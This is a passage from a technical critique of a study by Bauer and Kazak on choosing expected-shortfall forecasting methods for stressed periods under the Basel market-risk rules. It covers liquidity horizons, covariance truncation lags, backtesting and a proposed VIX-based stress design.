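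The bank has to find the 12-month period, searching back to at least 2007, in which its current portfolio would have suffered the largest loss. It considers all the relevant risk factors together, such as share prices and interest rates, so that the result reflects how they moved together under stress. Because some factors lack a long history, the bank may use a reduced set of factors for the stress period and scale up the result:

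$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathrm{ES}_{R,S}\times\max\left(1,\ \frac{\mathrm{ES}_{F,C}}{\mathrm{ES}_{R,C}}\right).$$

$R$ and $F$ stand for the reduced and full sets of factors, and $S$ and $C$ for the stress period and the latest 12 months. For a portfolio of one share with a long price history, the two sets are the same, so the result is the stressed ES.

The rules also assign each risk factor a liquidity horizon, which represents the time a bank would need to sell or hedge its exposure in a stressed market. It is 10 days for the share prices of large companies, 20 days for those of small companies, and up to 120 days for some other factors. The bank combines the horizons as follows:

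$$\mathrm{ES}=\sqrt{\mathrm{ES}_{10}(P)^2+\sum_{j\ge2}\left(\mathrm{ES}_{10}(P,j)\sqrt{\frac{LH_j-LH_{j-1}}{10}}\right)^2}.$$

The first term is the ten-day ES of the whole portfolio $P$. Each later term is also a ten-day ES, but only for the risk factors whose horizon is at least $LH_j$, with the other factors held constant. A factor with a 60-day horizon is therefore in the 20-day and 40-day groups too. Suppose a portfolio of large and small companies has a ten-day ES of 5, and the small companies' prices alone give an ES of 3. The formula then gives $\sqrt{5^2+3^2}\approx 5.8$.

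Bauer and Kazak's application departs from these rules. It treats each share as a separate risk factor with its own stress period, whereas a bank that holds many shares has one stress period for the whole portfolio. It reports results for horizons of one, ten and 20 days, but under the rules a bank cannot scale up a one-day ES to get the ten-day ES. For shares in large companies, the formula has only its first term, so it does not use a 20-day forecast either.

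Daily forecasts matter elsewhere in the rules. The bank multiplies its capital measure by at least 1.5, and this factor can rise by up to 0.5 if its daily 99 percent VaR forecasts perform poorly. This assessment of the forecasts uses current market conditions, not the stress period.

The stressed ES also differs from what the rules call a stress test. Better Regulation's copy of the rules lists regular stress tests as a separate condition for approving a bank's model.

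### The study

Bauer and Kazak compared about 20 methods for shares in large US companies. They selected methods using data from 2000 to 2014 and combined the selected methods' forecasts for 2015 to 2019. For each share and horizon, the stress regime was the worst period of 252 trading days, or about one year. They used only 100 bootstrap resamples, which makes p-values close to the test level imprecise.

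The results for the ten-day and 20-day horizons are identical in every table, although Bauer and Kazak describe the two stress periods as quite different. If these were forecasts of ten-day and 20-day losses, they should differ, because with independent daily returns the 20-day ES would be about 1.4 times the ten-day ES. Most likely, the horizon affects only the choice of stress period and the same period was chosen for both, though a coding or copying error is also possible. In either case, the 20-day results add no evidence beyond the ten-day results.

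The forecasts from the joint test raise a similar question. The one-day and ten-day figures are the same for most shares, but a ten-day ES should be about three times as large as a one-day ES.

### Bank of America

Bauer and Kazak also selected methods with the joint test of Borup and Thyrsgaard, using different estimates of the covariance matrix. The table shows the resulting one-day-ahead ES figures for Bank of America shares, calculated in the style of the Basel rules.

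| How the methods were selected | ES figure |
|---|---|
| Regime-wise sets | 17.01 |
| Joint test, sample covariance | 17.32 |
| Joint test, lag of a quarter of the sample | 37.98 |
| Joint test, lag of half the sample | 38.03 |

The joint test gives almost the same figure as the regime-wise sets when it uses the sample covariance. The figure more than doubles when the test uses a long truncation lag, which means that the estimate includes covariances between dates far apart. The large gap therefore comes from how the joint test estimates its covariance matrix, not from testing the regimes jointly.

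Lags this long make the test unreliable, but the direction of the error depends on whether the forecaster first subtracts the sample means. Suppose the forecaster does, and the weights on the covariances decline steadily to zero at the truncation lag. A lag of a quarter of the sample then leaves about as much information on each variance as six independent observations. That is far too little for a matrix covering 20 methods, so the test would reject much too often with the usual chi-squared critical values. The procedure could then end with a single method chosen largely by luck.

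If she does not subtract the means, the opposite happens. Let $Z$ be the matrix of loss differentials times test functions, with one row per date, $K$ the matrix of weights, and $\mathbf 1$ a vector of ones. The Wald statistic is then

$$W=\mathbf 1'Z(Z'KZ)^{-1}Z'\mathbf 1\ \le\ \mathbf 1'K^{-1}\mathbf 1\ \le\ 1+\frac nM,$$

where $n$ is the number of dates, $M$ is the lag and $n/M$ is a whole number. With a lag of a quarter of the sample, $W$ can never exceed 5, and with half the sample it can never exceed 3. Twenty methods give at least 19 means to test, for which the 5 percent critical value is 30.1. The test would never reject, and the combined forecast would include every method, however poor.

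The two long-lag figures are so close that the procedure probably selected nearly the same methods in both cases. They would be equal if the test had never rejected and the forecasts had equal weights, but they differ slightly.

### Is the lower figure better?

A lower ES forecast is not necessarily more accurate, but a bank may prefer 17 to 38 because its capital requirement would be less than half as large. If the true ES under stress were 38, a bank that forecast 17 would hold far too little capital.

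Bauer and Kazak do not compare their 2015–2019 forecasts with realised losses or count how often losses exceeded the forecasts, so their study does not show which figure is more accurate.

Comparing the two figures requires days of market stress that played no part in selecting the methods, such as those in March 2020, because a stressed ES describes losses in a crisis. On the returns from 2015 to 2019, the lower figure could look better even if it were much too low for a crisis. For example, if the true ES on an ordinary day were 4, the logarithmic loss function above would give a loss of 0.68 for a forecast of 17 and 1.36 for a forecast of 38.

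On such days, a forecaster could use the test from *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (Dimitriadis and Bayer, 2018), which needs only ES forecasts and returns. It estimates how the actual ES varies with the forecast. If the forecasts are correct, the relationship has an intercept of zero and a slope of one.

That test checks whether one method is correct but does not rank methods. To rank them, Fissler and colleagues recommend comparing a bank's method with a standard method, using a Diebold-Mariano test on the joint loss. They put a bank in the green zone if its method is significantly better, in the red zone if it is significantly worse, and in the yellow zone otherwise.

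In the simulation, the return was a signal plus noise, both with variance 1. The bank's method used the signal, and the standard method did not. With 250 days of data, the comparison placed the bank in the green zone in 87 percent of samples. When the regulator had the better method instead, traditional tests of correctness often still accepted the bank's simpler method.

A figure that combines several liquidity horizons is harder to check. In an article on the website of the financial data company MSCI, the risk researcher Carlo Acerbi warns that mixing horizons violates the tests' assumption that observations are independent over time. A bank can avoid this problem by testing the forecasts for each horizon separately.

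### One bad year is not a recurring regime

The theory requires each regime to keep recurring, but the stress regime is always just the worst 252 days, however long the sample. A worse year would replace those days instead of adding to them. The theorem's 95 percent coverage therefore does not apply to these confidence sets.

The worst year can be identified only after it is over, so selecting it also sorts forecasts by the outcome. Suppose volatility never changes and a method forecasts VaR perfectly. In an average year, losses exceed the forecast on about six days. In the worst of 15 years, meaning the one with the most such days, they exceed it on about 11. The method would look too optimistic in that year, and one that always exaggerated the risk could look better. Volatility also rises in real crises, but picking the worst year still adds this bias.

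If the ten-day and 20-day stress periods are the same, the regimes are not mutually exclusive either. This affects the regime-wise sets less, because each uses only its own dates. But a joint test could not include a separate indicator for each period, because the two indicators would be identical and the covariance matrix would have no inverse.

Even without these problems, one year contains little information about ES. Suppose that returns follow the Student-t distribution above and that two methods both forecast VaR correctly, but one takes its ES from the normal distribution. Under the logarithmic loss function, their expected losses differ by only 0.028 standard deviations of the loss differential. If the losses are independent over time, a two-sided 5 percent test would need about 10,000 days to detect the difference 80 percent of the time. With 252 days, the formula gives a power of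 about 7 percent. The normal approximation is also poor in a sample this short, as Bauer's simulation showed.

All 252 days also come from one crisis. With one crisis instead of two, the smallest detectable gap in the earlier calculation rises from 0.63 to about 0.89 standard deviations.

Some of the study's conclusions do not depend on the theorem. The sets are still useful for describing which methods had similar losses in a share's worst year, but they do not guarantee anything about the next crisis. The Bank of America figures show that a long truncation lag can greatly change the joint procedure's forecast, and that the two approaches can give similar forecasts when the joint test uses the sample covariance. The study does not establish that the selected methods forecast ES more accurately than the alternatives.

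### A design that would fit the theory

A better design would define stress by a condition that recurs and that the forecaster can observe in advance. For example, it could count a day as stressed if the VIX closed above 30 the day before the forecast. The researcher would fix this threshold before seeing the methods' losses and use it for every share, in line with the Basel requirement to assess all risk factors together. Since 1990, the VIX has exceeded 30 in several separate episodes, including 1998, 2008–2009 and 2020.

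The methods would use rolling estimation windows and forecast the ten-day return directly. If 8 percent of days in a 35-year sample are stressed, there would be about 700 forecasts for stressed days. Because ten-day returns overlap, these contain roughly as much information as 70 non-overlapping ones. A comparison of two methods would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about one third of a standard deviation. It could find large differences, but could not distinguish between the normal and Student-t methods in the example above.

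The bootstrap blocks should cover at least ten calendar days, and the critical values should allow for the short sample. The researcher should also report each method's average loss in each stress episode, to check that the ranking is the same across episodes.

To test whether the selection improves forecasts, the researcher could build the sets from data up to the end of 2014 and keep them fixed. She would then compare four combined forecasts on later stressed days: one from the regime-wise sets, one from the joint test, one from the ordinary model confidence set, and a plain average of all the methods. Each combination must forecast VaR as well as ES because the joint loss function uses both.

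A bank could still use its worst 12 months to calculate the stressed ES, as the Basel rules require. It would choose the forecasting method using data from the recurring regime, then apply that method to the worst year's market conditions.
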